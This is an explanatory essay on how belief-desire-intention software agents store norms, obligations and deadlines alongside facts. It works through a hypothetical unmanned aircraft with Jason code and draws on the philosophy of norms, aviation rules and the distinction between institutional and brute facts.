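# Norms as Beliefs: How Software Agents Store Obligations and Deadlines Alongside Facts

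## Belief bases, norms and the example of an unmanned aircraft

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that its designer describes in terms of beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires or goals (what it works towards) and intentions (what it has committed itself to doing). The model has roots in philosophical work by Michael Bratman and Daniel Dennett in the 1980s, and engineers have since built a family of programming languages around it. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg distinguish beliefs from knowledge in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* because beliefs may be false. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, who wrote a BDI agent to fly a simulated aircraft, call the architecture metaphorical in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* and do not suppose that the program believes things as a pilot does.

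An agent alone in the world could have habits, but it has norms only once it shares its surroundings with others. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) presents norms as regulating the dealings between an individual and a society without physically constraining anyone. An agent can therefore break a norm, as a robot does when it enters a room that a rule forbids it to enter. The agent's designer has to decide how the agent should represent norms, and one option is to store them where it already keeps its facts.

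### How the agent runs

Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) write the BDI cycle as a set of short algorithms in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*. The program repeats four steps while it runs.

1. It collects the current percepts, which are symbolic statements from the sensors, such as an altitude.
2. It compares the percepts with its stored beliefs. For each new percept it adds a belief and raises an event, written with a plus sign. For each belief that matches no current percept it deletes the belief and raises an event with a minus sign.
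3. It picks one event and looks for a plan that responds to it. If it finds one, the plan becomes an intention or joins an existing one.
4. It executes the next action of one of its intentions.

A plan has a triggering event, a context (a condition on the agent's beliefs) and a body of actions and subgoals. Jason, a widely used interpreter for the agent language AgentSpeak, puts the three in that order:

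```
+overhead(P) : reporting_point(P) <- !report(P).
```

Under this plan, when the agent comes to believe that it is over some point P, and it believes P is a reporting point, it takes on the goal of reporting P. The exclamation mark signals a goal, and the capital letter marks a variable. By default, Jason handles the oldest event first, uses the first plan in the file whose context holds, and takes turns among its intentions, as the online introduction *Tutorial 3* explains. Turn-taking matters for an aircraft because an agent halfway through a long procedure still picks up a new instruction.

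### What the belief base holds

A belief base is the finite list of statements and rules that an agent stores explicitly. Each statement is an atom, which is a predicate with its arguments, such as `altitude(5000)`. A rule has a head and a body, separated by `:-`, and lets the agent derive the head whenever the body holds.

The Jason interpreter also automatically labels every belief with its source. The label is `percept` for sensor data, `self` for a note that the agent made while executing a plan, or the name of another agent. When another agent sends a "tell" message, Jason by default adds the content to the belief base under the sender's name, which raises an event just as a percept would. The programmer can use the label in a plan's context to require that the sender be trustworthy. The Jason tutorial warns that the belief that the sender is trustworthy must itself have the source `self`,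 or a malicious agent could first send a message declaring itself trustworthy.

In a plan's context, `not cleared` succeeds whenever the agent cannot derive `cleared` from its belief base, which logicians call negation as failure. It succeeds both when the agent knows that no clearance exists and when it has no information either way, two situations a pilot would distinguish. Jason uses `~cleared` for the stored belief that `cleared` is false, so a programmer can test for ignorance with `not cleared & not ~cleared`.

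What an agent stores is less than what follows from it. Take three lines:

```
overhead(alpha).
reporting_point(alpha).
at_reporting_point :- overhead(P) & reporting_point(P).
```

The belief base has these three entries. The belief set is everything that follows logically from them, including `at_reporting_point`, which is not stored as a separate fact. In classical logic the belief set is infinite, since it also contains every tautology and every statement of the form "the aircraft is over ALPHA or it is snowing in Oslo". No program writes all of this out, and Jason derives an answer only when a query requires it. Two different belief bases can also share one belief set. If the programmer adds `at_reporting_point` as a fourth entry, nothing new follows. But once the aircraft has flown on and `overhead(alpha)` is deleted, the original agent no longer believes `at_reporting_point`, while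 the agent with the fourth entry still does, even though it is now false.

### Norms, obligations, prohibitions and permissions

A norm is a general rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted, usually under a condition. For example, whoever passes a reporting point must report it. An obligation is the duty that a particular agent acquires when the condition is met. Deriving this obligation from the norm and the met condition is called detachment.

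Not all authors use the words this way. In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, Dignum, Morley and colleagues treat an obligation as a requirement backed by a specific punishment, and a norm as a standard that group members follow without such a punishment. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg come closer to treating norms as general and obligations as particular. They describe norms as stable and abstract, while obligations usually result from something the agent itself did, such as placing an order.

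The deontic terms (from the Greek for what is binding) reduce to one. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, follow a standard convention. Write O*p* for "*p* is obligatory". Then

- *p* is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: F*p* = O¬*p*
- *p* is permitted when it is not forbidden: P*p* = ¬F*p* = ¬O¬*p*

A ban on descending is thus a duty not to descend, and permission to descend is the absence of such a ban. This definition of permission causes problems under negation as failure, where an agent treats every missing entry as false. If nobody loaded the rule prohibiting a manoeuvre, the agent will conclude that the manoeuvre is permitted. To prevent this, a designer can store permissions as explicit entries.

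Obligations also differ in how they relate to time. An achievement obligation requires the agent to bring something about at least once before a deadline, so one report before the deadline fulfils an obligation to report. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep a condition true throughout a period, so a single unauthorised descent breaches an obligation to hold an altitude, even if the aircraft climbs back. Gwendolen, the language in which Webster and colleagues programmed their aircraft, has corresponding goal types for achieving and maintaining a state.

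### Why designers made norms explicit

The Jason plan that reports each reporting point is an example of hard-wiring, because it makes an agent do what a norm requires although no norm appears among the agent's beliefs. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, describes a simple flight agent of this kind, with rules such as "IF aircraft_approaching_head_on THEN turn_right". The agent in the more elaborate aircraft of Webster, Cameron and colleagues is also hard-wired. It stores a taxi clearance from air traffic control as a belief, and its plans ask for a taxi route only once that belief is present. The rule that no aircraft may taxi without permission is kept outside the agent's beliefs, in a list of properties that a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program, tests against the agent.

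A fixed program has a considerable advantage, because an engineer can check it exhaustively before the aircraft flies. The team formulated twenty-three properties for this check, but it does not cover a norm that arrives by radio in mid-flight.

The case against hard-wiring norms goes back to 2000, when Dignum, Morley and colleagues gave two reasons. First, circumstances change, so a norm may become obsolete or need modifying. Second, agents meet agents from other systems that follow different norms, and representing norms explicitly lets them reason about the difference. If an aircraft crosses into airspace with a different reporting rule, only one entry has to change, whereas an aircraft with hard-wired norms needs new plans.

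They also wanted the agent to decide whether to comply. If norms only filter the agent's possible goals, it obeys whenever obedience is feasible and cannot weigh norms that conflict with each other or with what it is already doing. Two of the three air rules that Webster, Fisher and colleagues formalised can conflict in this way. One requires a right turn when two aircraft approach head-on, and the other requires all turns near an aerodrome to go left unless the pilot is told otherwise. Webster and colleagues wrote an exception for approaching objects into the formula for the aerodrome rule. That works for two rules known in advance, but less well for the full British Rules of the Air, which they estimate at about 15,000 words.

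Once norms are explicit, they can easily be stored as beliefs. Dignum, Morley and colleagues briefly argue that norms "can be considered a form of beliefs" because they may change and because an agent may have an incomplete or mistaken picture of them. However, their design assumes that norms are fixed in advance and leaves aside how agents would communicate or update them, so their interpreter does not yet handle changing norms.

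### Aircraft U

In this hypothetical example, an unmanned aircraft, U, is flying at 5,000 feet under air traffic control. The controller instructs it to maintain that altitude until cleared otherwise. U must also report within 60 seconds of passing a point called ALPHA. It passes ALPHA at *t* = 300 seconds, so its deadline for reporting is *t* = 360.

The example is built from ordinary aviation practice, and only the 60 seconds are invented. The glossary of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines maintaining an altitude as remaining at it. "MAINTAIN (altitude)" is also a standard data-link message in the FAA's *Section 3. En Route Procedures*, and the crew can answer WILCO (understood and will comply) or UNABLE. *IFR communications* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires pilots flying on instruments in controlled airspace to report the time and altitude of passing each designated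 point "as soon as possible", which gives a programmer no number to use.

At *t* = 300, U's belief base could look like this, with facts and duties in one list:

```
altitude(5000)[source(percept)].
clock(300)[source(percept)].
passed(alpha, 300)[source(self)].
reporting_point(alpha)[source(controller)].
obliged(u, maintain, altitude(5000), new_clearance)[source(controller)].
obliged(u, achieve, reported(P), T+60) :- reporting_point(P) & passed(P, T).
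```

The first four lines are facts. The fifth is a maintenance obligation, and its four places give the agent under the duty, the kind of duty, its content and what ends it. The sixth line is a norm, written as a rule. Together with the two facts about ALPHA it yields

```
obliged(u, achieve, reported(alpha), 360)
```

which is detachment carried out by the same machinery that derived `at_reporting_point`. This obligation belongs to U's belief set and not to its belief base, and the difference has a practical consequence. Events arise when the agent adds something to the base. Nothing adds the derived obligation, so a plan waiting for `+obliged(...)` would never start, and U would have a duty to report without anything prompting it to do so. The programmer can repair this with a plan that responds to `+passed(P, T)` by writing the obligation into the base. Dignum, Morley and colleagues build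 the repair into the interpreter, which posts a special "deontic event" whenever the condition of a norm comes true.

The update step also causes a problem. In the simplified version that Bordini and colleagues give, the agent deletes every belief that its sensors do not currently confirm. The altimeter confirms 5,000 feet on every cycle, but no sensor detects obligations, so the controller's instruction would be deleted one cycle after it arrived. The fact `passed(alpha, 300)` would be deleted too, which shows that the step separates what U perceives now from everything else it has to remember, rather than facts from norms. An interpreter can prevent these losses by using the source labels to confine the deletion to beliefs with the source `percept`.

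An entry in the list does not make U comply. The controller's "tell" message gives U a belief that it has a duty, but U still needs a plan to turn that belief into action. Jason also has an "achieve" message, which gives the receiver a goal directly. A controller that used it might get the behaviour it wanted, but U would have no record of the obligation and no way to detect that it had failed to meet it.

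The list raises two questions. The first is whether any principle separates the altitude and the clock from the duties, or whether designers who keep duties in a separate store do so for convenience. The second is whether entries that concern the future can be stored, derived, updated and deleted like the others. At *t* = 300, the altimeter reading, the passing of ALPHA and the fact that U owes a report are all settled. It is not settled whether U will have sent the report by *t* = 360, or whether it will hold 5,000 feet until a clearance comes, and nobody yet knows when that will be.

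## What an agent believes when it believes a norm

U's belief base contains `obliged(u, maintain, altitude(5000), new_clearance)`. A programmer who saw this might say that U "has a norm", which could mean any of four things.

1. The controller has uttered an instruction. The words "maintain 5,000" went out by radio at a particular moment.
2. A norm is in force. From that moment until the controller clears U to another altitude, U has a duty to stay at 5,000 feet.
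3. U believes that the norm is in force. This belief is the line quoted above.
4. U has adopted the norm. It has taken on the goal of holding 5,000 feet and rejects plans that would take it higher or lower.

Each of these can hold without the next. An instructor who says the same words in a classroom exercise puts no aircraft under a duty. If U restarts mid-flight and loses its memory, U still has the duty but no longer believes it does. And U may believe it has the duty but descend anyway because another aircraft is heading straight for it.

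The distinction between a norm and the words that express it comes from Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *Norms, Language and Truth*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*. He calls the words a norm-formulation, a term that also covers traffic lights and gestures. He uses "prescription" for a norm that an authority gives to someone. In the next chapter, *Norms and Existence*, he argues that giving a prescription sets up a relationship between the two parties, and that the prescription exists only as long as the relationship does. A log of radio messages is therefore not yet a list of duties, because "The controller told U to maintain 5,000 feet" will still be true next week, after the duty has ended.

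Von Wright also holds that a command exists only if its recipient is able to obey it. If an officer tells a soldier who cannot swim to swim across a river, on his view the officer has tried to give a command but none exists. The ability required is general, because if it meant success on a particular occasion, every failed attempt to obey an order would abolish the order. So U keeps its duty when a gust pushes it down to 4,900 feet, but an aircraft that cannot fly at 30,000 feet never acquires a duty to climb there.

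### The argument that norms cannot be beliefs

A philosopher could object to storing norms as beliefs as follows.

1. To believe something is to take it to be true, so whatever an agent believes must be true or false.
2. A prescription such as "maintain 5,000" is neither true nor false.
3. Therefore no agent can believe a prescription.

Von Wright accepts step 2 and asks whether anyone would call "Open the door" or "No through traffic" true or false. But he does not apply it to every norm. He is unsure how practical rules such as "to catch the train, leave now" relate to truth, and he sets moral principles aside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* explains that non-cognitivists think moral sentences lack truth-values too. Whether they are right does not affect U, because U takes its duties from a controller and from regulations.

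If prescriptions lack truth-values, it is also unclear how anyone can reason with them. The philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised this problem in the late 1930s, and Alf Ross named it Jørgensen's dilemma. Hilpinen (2006) sets out the dilemma in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*. A conclusion follows from premises if it cannot be false when they are true. Imperatives are never true or false, so they can be neither premises nor conclusions. Yet some inferences with imperatives seem inescapable. In Jørgensen's example, "Love your neighbour as yourself" and "Love yourself" together seem to yield "Love your neighbour".

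U makes this kind of inference when it derives its duty to report ALPHA from the reporting norm. If the norm and the duty were commands, this derivation would not be a valid inference in the standard sense, even if Jason ran it without problems.

In 1939, Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey proposed replacing truth with satisfaction, a property that commands can have. A command is satisfied when what it commands is the case. Jørgensen preferred to keep truth, and considered two ways of pairing each command with a statement so that logic could apply to the statements.

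The simpler pairing drops the command and keeps its content, so "maintain 5,000" becomes "U maintains 5,000 feet". One command then follows from another exactly when its content follows from the other's content. This content would be useless as an entry in a belief base. U already has `altitude(5000)` from its altimeter, and if U sank to 4,000 feet, the entry would become false and disappear when U most needed a record of its duty. Recording whether U satisfies the instruction would not help either, because that depends on U's altitude, not on whether anyone still requires U to maintain it.

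The other pairing turns the command into a report: "There is a person who is commanding that U maintain 5,000 feet." This report is either true or false, and U losing altitude does not make it false. It is much closer to what a designer wants to store.

### Norms and propositions about norms

Von Wright works out a similar idea with the sentence "You may park your car in front of my house." When the owner says this to give a visitor permission, it is neither true nor false. The owner can also use it to tell the visitor what the local parking regulations allow, and then it may well be false. Von Wright calls the sentence in this informative use a normative statement. The existence of a norm makes it true, and he calls the proposition that a norm exists a norm-proposition. A norm-proposition may record a fact about a norm without prescribing anything, as Åqvist (2008) notes in discussing the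 same distinction.

The distinction also explains mistakes about rules. A beginner who thinks pawns can move backwards has a false belief about chess, but the mistake doesn't add a false rule to the game.

The line in U's belief base is best read as a norm-proposition. On this reading, U believes that the controller's instruction is in force, not the instruction itself, so the objection is correct about prescriptions but does not apply to the line.

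This replaces the claim that norms are beliefs with a more modest one, that an agent's representations of norms are beliefs. The norm and the belief are separate, since either can exist without the other. U still has the duty after deleting the line. If the controller cancels the instruction while U's receiver is down, the duty ends but the line remains. Dignum, Morley and colleagues counted norms as beliefs partly because an agent's picture of them may be mistaken. But the picture can be mistaken only if it is separate from the norms, so their reason supports the more modest claim.

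Hilpinen defends the stronger view that a command and a report of it have the same content, which here would be "U is required to maintain 5,000 feet". A controller with the proper authority makes this true by saying it as a command, and anyone else who says it describes what the controller has made true. If Hilpinen is right, U believes exactly what the controller's instruction expressed, and Jørgensen's dilemma is resolved because logic can apply to these contents as it does to any others.

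His view runs into difficulty when norms conflict. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, whom he is answering, point out that a legislator can issue two incompatible norms. If O<sub>S</sub>*p* means "*p* is obligatory according to system S", then O<sub>S</sub>*p* and O<sub>S</sub>¬*p* can both be true, since each only reports what S contains. But if U's belief base holds O*p* and O¬*p*, with no mention of a system, U's beliefs contradict each other under the usual rules of deontic logic.

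Hilpinen answers that the context supplies the system, roughly as it supplies the place when someone says "here". This seems fine for people talking about one country's traffic rules, but a program has only the context its programmer gives it. Jason's source label could supply this context, since an entry labelled `source(controller)` records what the controller requires, and U can hold it alongside a conflicting entry from a different source. But the label turns the entry back into a statement about a particular authority's norms. Hilpinen's view therefore works well for an agent with one consistent authority, but a designer who expects conflicts will end up storing norm-propositions.

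A designer who does this gives up little in logic. *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* denies that there is any such logic, and argues that a deontic logic of descriptive sentences is enough to explain how people reason about what given imperatives require. U can then derive its duty to report by ordinary inference from statements that are true or false. But these beliefs don't guide action by themselves, since an aviation historian could hold all of U's beliefs about the instruction and have no reason to act on them.

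### From a normative belief to a normative goal

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi spent years studying how norms pass from belief into action. Castelfranchi (2013) restates their account in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*. They hold that a norm works through minds that represent it as a norm, and they trace its path through the mind of the agent that must obey it.

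The agent first comes to believe that a message is a norm issued by someone with authority, and that the norm applies to itself in the present situation. It may then form a normative goal, the goal of doing what the norm requires. It weighs its reasons for and against obeying, and if it decides to obey, the goal becomes an intention, though the agent may still accidentally fail to carry it out.

The step from belief to goal rests on what Castelfranchi calls goal-adoption. In a slightly tidied notation, agent *x* adopts the goal *p* from agent *y* when

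Goal-adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*)))

Here *x* has the goal *p* because it believes that *y* has the goal *p*, and for as long as *y* has it. Let *x* be U, *y* the controller and *p* the state of U being at 5,000 feet. If U comes to believe that the controller now wants it at 7,000 feet, it no longer has a reason to hold 5,000 and should drop that goal. An aircraft that flies at 5,000 feet because the winds are good there behaves just like U for the moment, but it will change altitude when the wind changes, not when the controller wants it to climb.

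Unlike a personal request, a norm addresses a class. The agent believes that the authority wants every member of some class *C* to do a certain thing. To form a goal of its own from this belief, the agent must also believe that it belongs to *C*.

An agent that only recognised rules could do no more than list them. Conte and Castelfranchi add the belief that the rule applies to oneself, a goal that depends on what the authority wants, and a decision about whether to pursue that goal. They also hold that norms give agents goals they would not otherwise have had, as well as ruling out some of the things they already wanted to do. Castelfranchi concludes that an architecture with only beliefs, desires and intentions is too simple, because duties come from outside the agent and are not desires.

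The agent can drop a normative goal because the goal clashes with something it wants more, or because the norm clashes with another norm that it accepts. It may also conclude that it does not belong to the class, or find compliance physically impossible. As Castelfranchi puts it, "we can refuse to do the action but we cannot cancel the duty." If, to avoid a collision, U drops the goal of holding 5,000 feet, it can still believe that the instruction was in force, and so it can tell the controller that it has deviated.

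He goes further and holds that a norm ideally requires people to obey because they recognise the authority, so accidental conformity does not count. This is plausible for one of his examples, a passenger who gives up a bus seat to someone with a right to it. It is less plausible for altitudes, because a controller who needs two aircraft a thousand feet apart gets that separation whatever the motives for complying. The controller does care why U is at 5,000 feet, but mainly because the reason determines what U will do next.

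Castelfranchi accepts that obeying a norm can become routine, as when a driver stops at a red light without thinking. If an ambulance comes up behind, the driver can still recall the rule and decide to break it. An aircraft with hard-wired norms also obeys them routinely, but it has no belief about them to recall.

### What people say and what they believe

So far the controller's words have been a good guide to what the controller wants, but people's words are a less reliable guide to their personal wishes. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) distinguishes normative testimony, a statement in ordinary language that introduces a norm, from normative belief, a person's belief in a norm.

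In their example, a woman called Karli says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says her husband may hear which prescriptions she takes. After she has children, she says they must hear about her health conditions. Suppose an assistant has heard only the first statement, and Karli's mother asks about the prescriptions. The statement covers the request, so the assistant infers that Karli believes it should not tell her mother. This is an estimate, because Karli may be happy for her mother to know and never have mentioned the exception.

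Olson and colleagues built a dialogue agent, SocialBot, that makes such estimates. It stores each user's statements separately and applies rules that let a later exception override an earlier ban. If it cannot derive that a user permits something, it assumes the user believes it is impermissible. This is negation as failure again, and here it means that SocialBot attributes a belief to Karli because of something she did not say. For medical records, wrongly assuming a ban is probably better than wrongly assuming permission.

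SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues of the team's test, which concerned harmless preferences such as favourite drinks. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the result shows that the program applies its rules faithfully, but not how often those rules would match what a real Karli believes.

Karli's normative belief also differs in kind from U's. Karli holds her own view that people should not share her records, whereas U believes that an instruction is in force, and could believe this even if it thought the instruction foolish. SocialBot has a belief about Karli's belief. An agent that adopted every normative belief it learned about would be dangerous. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) similarly separates which norms a population believes from which norms are true. For example, a researcher can establish that Nazis believed in enslaving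 Jewish people without accepting any such norm.

In the aircraft case, the controller's instruction creates the duty. If the controller privately thinks 6,000 feet would be better but says 5,000, U has a duty to hold 5,000. Karli's words, by contrast, are evidence of what she wants.

SocialBot has normative beliefs but forms no normative goals. It uses its norms to check that a plan is permissible before carrying it out. Karli's statement that it *must* tell her children about her health allows it to answer if they ask, but does not prompt it to tell them. Olson and colleagues chose this limitation deliberately, and it suits an assistant that answers questions. An aircraft built the same way would reject a plan to descend, but it would never send the report on ALPHA unless something else prompted it to.

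### Two hard cases

Suppose U is flying in northern airspace, and its belief base also contains a rule from the neighboring southern airspace, where aircraft must report within 30 seconds. Now suppose instead that the controller tells another aircraft to climb to 9,000 feet, and U mistakes the call sign for its own. In both cases, someone has issued a norm that does not bind U.

| | In force for U? | What U believes | Does U adopt it? |
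|---|---|---|---|
| Southern reporting rule | No | It binds aircraft in the south | No |
| Instruction to climb | No | It binds U | Yes |

The southern rule is the easier case. Von Wright, in *The Analysis of Norms*, lists the subject, meaning whoever the norm addresses, as one of the six components of a prescription. A designer can write the subject into the condition of the rule:

```
obliged(A, achieve, reported(P), T+30) :-
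    inside(A, south) & reporting_point(P) & passed(A, P, T).
```

While U is in the north, it has no duties under this rule. It can still use the rule to derive the duties of other aircraft, and expect a report from one that has just passed a point in the south. When U crosses into the south, `inside(u, south)` becomes true and U can derive its own duties from the rule.

Legal philosophers have long described this detached kind of knowledge, and *The dialectic of real and ideal in the phenomenology of the normative* (Di Lucia and Passerini Glazel, 2026) brings several of them together. Ota Weinberger separated knowing that an "ought" holds for some group from experiencing it as an "ought". Adolf Reinach observed that knowledge of an obligation is the same whether it is one's own or someone else's, but people can feel bound only by their own. Hans Kelsen remarked that even an anarchist could,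 as a professor of law, describe the law as valid without approving of it. U knows the southern rule in this detached way. It could also adopt the rule voluntarily and report within 30 seconds in the north, but a report after 50 seconds would not violate any norm there.

The mistaken climb is harder because U finds no violation when it checks its belief base. It believes that its duty to hold 5,000 feet has ended and that a duty to climb has replaced it. But the original instruction is still in force, so U violates it by climbing.

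Something similar happened to a Northwest Airlines pilot named Merrell. According to the US Court of Appeals' *FAA v. Merrell*, he climbed away from his assigned altitude of 17,000 feet, reached 18,200 before he could comply with the controller's order to return, and lost the required separation from other traffic. In 1995 the FAA charged him with flying contrary to an instruction and with following a clearance meant for another aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board found no violation because, as the pilots' association AOPA summarises the Board's case law in its *Regulatory Brief*, a pilot is not responsible if he reads an instruction back in full but wrongly and the controller fails to correct him. AOPA opposed the FAA's contrary rule, *Pilot Responsibility for Compliance With Air Traffic Control Clearances and Instructions* (1999). The court overturned the Board's finding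 later that year, according to Code7700's *Clearance readback case law*.

The dispute was about who should bear responsibility for the error. A false belief in a duty to climb might excuse a pilot, but it does not create the duty. That distinction is harder to draw under the theory of Leon Petrażycki, an early twentieth-century legal theorist whom Di Lucia and Passerini Glazel discuss. He held that norms are projections of people's mental states and do not exist outside their minds. If so, an imagined duty is as real as any other for the person who feels it. His theory may explain well why a pilot climbs, but it gives the controller no basis for telling the pilot that he was mistaken about his duty.

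Suppose the controller's first instruction was "maintain 5,000" but U heard 9,000. For von Wright, a prescription exists only if the authority makes it known to the subject, so the controller may only have tried to command U to hold 5,000 feet. But the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, forbids flying contrary to an instruction except in an emergency, and as the court read it, the section does not excuse a pilot for relying on a readback. A designer therefore has to take the meaning of "in force" from the rules of the domain where the agent will work.

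The same section requires a pilot who is uncertain about a clearance to ask at once. This only helps an agent that has doubts, and U has none. Meanwhile the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* tells pilots to comply promptly, which leaves little time for checking. U can at least read every instruction back, and it can store what it heard separately from the duty it inferred:

```
heard(controller, climb(9000), 410).
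obliged(u, achieve, altitude(9000), new_clearance).
```

If the controller replies that the instruction was for someone else, U deletes the second line and restores its duty to hold 5,000 feet. It keeps the first line, which still accurately records what U thought the controller said at *t* = 410 and explains why U began to climb.

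## Whether the division between facts and norms is principled

The division of U's belief base into facts and norms is principled only if it meets two conditions. First, a criterion must place every entry on one side or the other, so that the designer does not have to decide case by case. Second, the two kinds must need different processing, so that a program that handled them alike would make mistakes. Dividing the entries alphabetically would meet the first condition but not the second.

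Six entries serve as a sorting test. For the fourth, suppose that U is taxiing after landing and that the limit is in km/h.

1. The altitude is 5,000 feet.
2. The controller said "maintain 5,000".
3. This is controlled airspace.
4. The speed limit is 50.
5. U must report by *t* = 360.
6. U has violated its duty.

Four criteria look promising: direction of fit, source, evidence and role in action. The table gives the results for the first three. It omits role in action because the result for every entry depends on which plans U has.

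| Entry | Direction of fit | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altitude is 5,000 feet | Fact | Fact | Fact |
| The controller said "maintain 5,000" | Fact | Unclear | Fact |
| This is controlled airspace | Fact | Norm | Both |
| The speed limit is 50 | Both | Depends on how U learned it | Norm |
| U must report by *t* = 360 | Both | Neither | Both |
| U has violated its duty | Fact | Neither | Both |

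### Direction of fit

Direction of fit concerns what should change when a sentence does not match the world. Stovall distinguishes descriptive sentences, which have a mind-to-world direction of fit, from prescriptions and statements of intention, which have a world-to-mind direction. For example, if a flight log records 5,000 feet for a stretch that the aircraft flew at 4,000, someone should correct the log. If the flight plan specifies 5,000 feet and the aircraft is at 4,000, the pilot should climb rather than change the plan.

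Suppose U sinks to 4,000 feet. It should replace `altitude(5000)` but keep the entry for the controller's instruction, record a violation and climb. Correcting both entries would delete a duty whenever U failed to fulfil it, while correcting neither would leave U flying on an old altimeter reading. So direction of fit easily meets the condition about processing.

Sorting entries into facts and norms is harder. The entry "U must report by *t* = 360" is a belief that a duty is in force, and this belief can be wrong. If the controller has waived the report, U should delete the entry, just as it would delete an old altitude. U should therefore correct the entry when it doesn't match the norms in force, and record a violation when U's behavior doesn't match the entry. The speed limit works the same way, since U can be wrong about the limit and can also exceed it.

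A designer can apply this by asking whether U can fall short of what an entry requires while the entry stays true. U can do so with the speed limit and the duty to report, but not with the altitude, the airspace or the violation, because these entries require nothing. "The controller said 'maintain 5,000'" also requires nothing, although this is less obvious because U can descend while the sentence stays true. Descending is a violation only if the instruction is still in force, and a record of the controller's words doesn't establish that.

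*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) treats the speed limit as a belief and obeying it as a goal. It presents a belief language for vehicles, in which the vehicle has a knowledge base of statements that it treats as true, although they may be false. Engineers supply some of them, and trusted sources such as a traffic control system supply others during the trip. One statement from a trusted source is that the speed limit in settled areas is 50 km/h. It appears next to the statement that the vehicle will be on the highway for the next 20 minutes, and nothing marks it as a different kind of entry. The language has an operator K for what the vehicle believes and temporal operators such as □ ("always"), but no operator for "ought". Rakow does, however, include "do not exceed the speed limit" among the goals of a typical mission.

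The limit thus turns up twice, and Rakow's notation can show why one entry would not do. Here are two ways to put the limit into the knowledge base:

- K□(settled → limit = 50)
- K□(settled → speed ≤ 50)

The first formula makes the vehicle believe that a certain limit always applies in settled areas, while the second makes it believe that it never drives faster than 50 there. In Rakow's framework a belief is a set of possible worlds, and a vehicle whose beliefs respect its knowledge base considers only worlds in which every entry is true. With the second formula, the vehicle would therefore be unable to consider that it might be speeding. The same condition, □(settled → speed ≤ 50), is harmless as a goal, because the vehicle then uses it to compare possible futures, and a future in which it speeds fails the goal but is still possible.

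### Source, evidence and role in action

Jason labels every belief with its source, but the source does not show whether the belief is a fact or a norm. Authorities pass on facts as well as norms. A controller tells pilots about wind and traffic, and U learned from the controller that ALPHA is a reporting point. Sensors can also deliver norms. If U's camera reads a "50" sign, the limit arrives as a percept, while the same limit sent by radio arrives with the source `controller`. U derives its duty to report from a rule and from having passed ALPHA, so that duty comes directly from neither a sensor nor an authority. Rakow does not distinguish perceptions from messages. The source is still worth recording because it helps U decide whom to believe and who can cancel an entry.

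Evidence is a somewhat better criterion. An altimeter reading of 4,000 feet refutes "the altitude is 5,000" but has no bearing on whether U has a duty to be at 5,000. To find out about the duty, U has to check what the controller or the regulator has done. But half of the test entries need both kinds of evidence. U needs its position and the regulator's published boundary to know that it is in controlled airspace. It needs the clock, its transmission log and the reporting rule to know that it has violated its duty to report. An agent also learns by observation what a regulator has published. The only difference left is that U's failure to comply is not evidence against the duty, and this is the same difference that direction of fit describes.

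U's plans don't fit the division by role in action, on which facts inform an agent and norms prompt it to act. The hard-wired plan for reporting points starts when U comes to believe `overhead(alpha)`, which is a plain fact. The reporting rule of the southern airspace is a norm, but it can stay in U's belief base for years without prompting anything.

The link is no tighter in people. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, describes someone who believes he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authority. If he is sure that he won't be caught and won't feel guilty, he may have no motivation to report it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) claims more generally that there is a gap between what we ought to do and what to do, whatever sense one gives to "ought". If that is right, even a complete and correct list of duties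 would not settle what U will do. Role in action usefully separates the norms U has adopted from those it has not, but that is a different distinction from the one between facts and norms.

### Institutional facts

No instrument aboard U can detect controlled airspace, because the air is the same on both sides of the boundary. The airspace is controlled only because a regulator made it so. The philosopher John Searle called such facts institutional facts and contrasted them with brute facts, such as an aircraft's altitude, which hold without any institution.

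Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning about constitutive norms in BDI agents*, use Searle's account to build agents that keep track of institutional facts. Searle distinguished regulative norms, which govern behaviour that exists anyway, from constitutive norms, which create new kinds of behaviour and fact. A constitutive norm lays down that X counts as Y in context C. Raising an arm counts as bidding, for instance, but only in an auction. Criado and colleagues write such a norm as a triple of a brute fact, an institutional fact and a context. One of their examples comes from Spain, where driving above 50 km/h in a town counts as a driving offence. As a Jason rule it could look like this:

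```
driving_offence(V) :- speed(V, S) & in_town(V) & S > 50.
```

The rule contains no "ought", so an agent could use it to count offences without treating them as wrong. To treat them as wrong, it also needs a regulative norm that forbids driving offences. Separating the two kinds of norm saves work, since one regulative norm can cover many constitutive ones. For example, looking at a book in an exam and looking at another player's cards both count as cheating, so a single ban on cheating covers both.

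U's duty to report passes through several such steps. Its position is a brute fact. The position counts as controlled airspace, which is an institutional fact, and the regulations require aircraft flying on instruments there to report. When U passes ALPHA, it acquires a duty. If the clock then reaches 360 and U has sent nothing, its silence counts as a violation, which is another institutional fact. So "U has violated its duty" is a fact by direction of fit, even though U needs a norm to derive it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes an earlier learning agent that works this way. The environment returns a set of labels for each state the agent visits, constitutive norms determine from the labels whether it has committed a violation, and the agent adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

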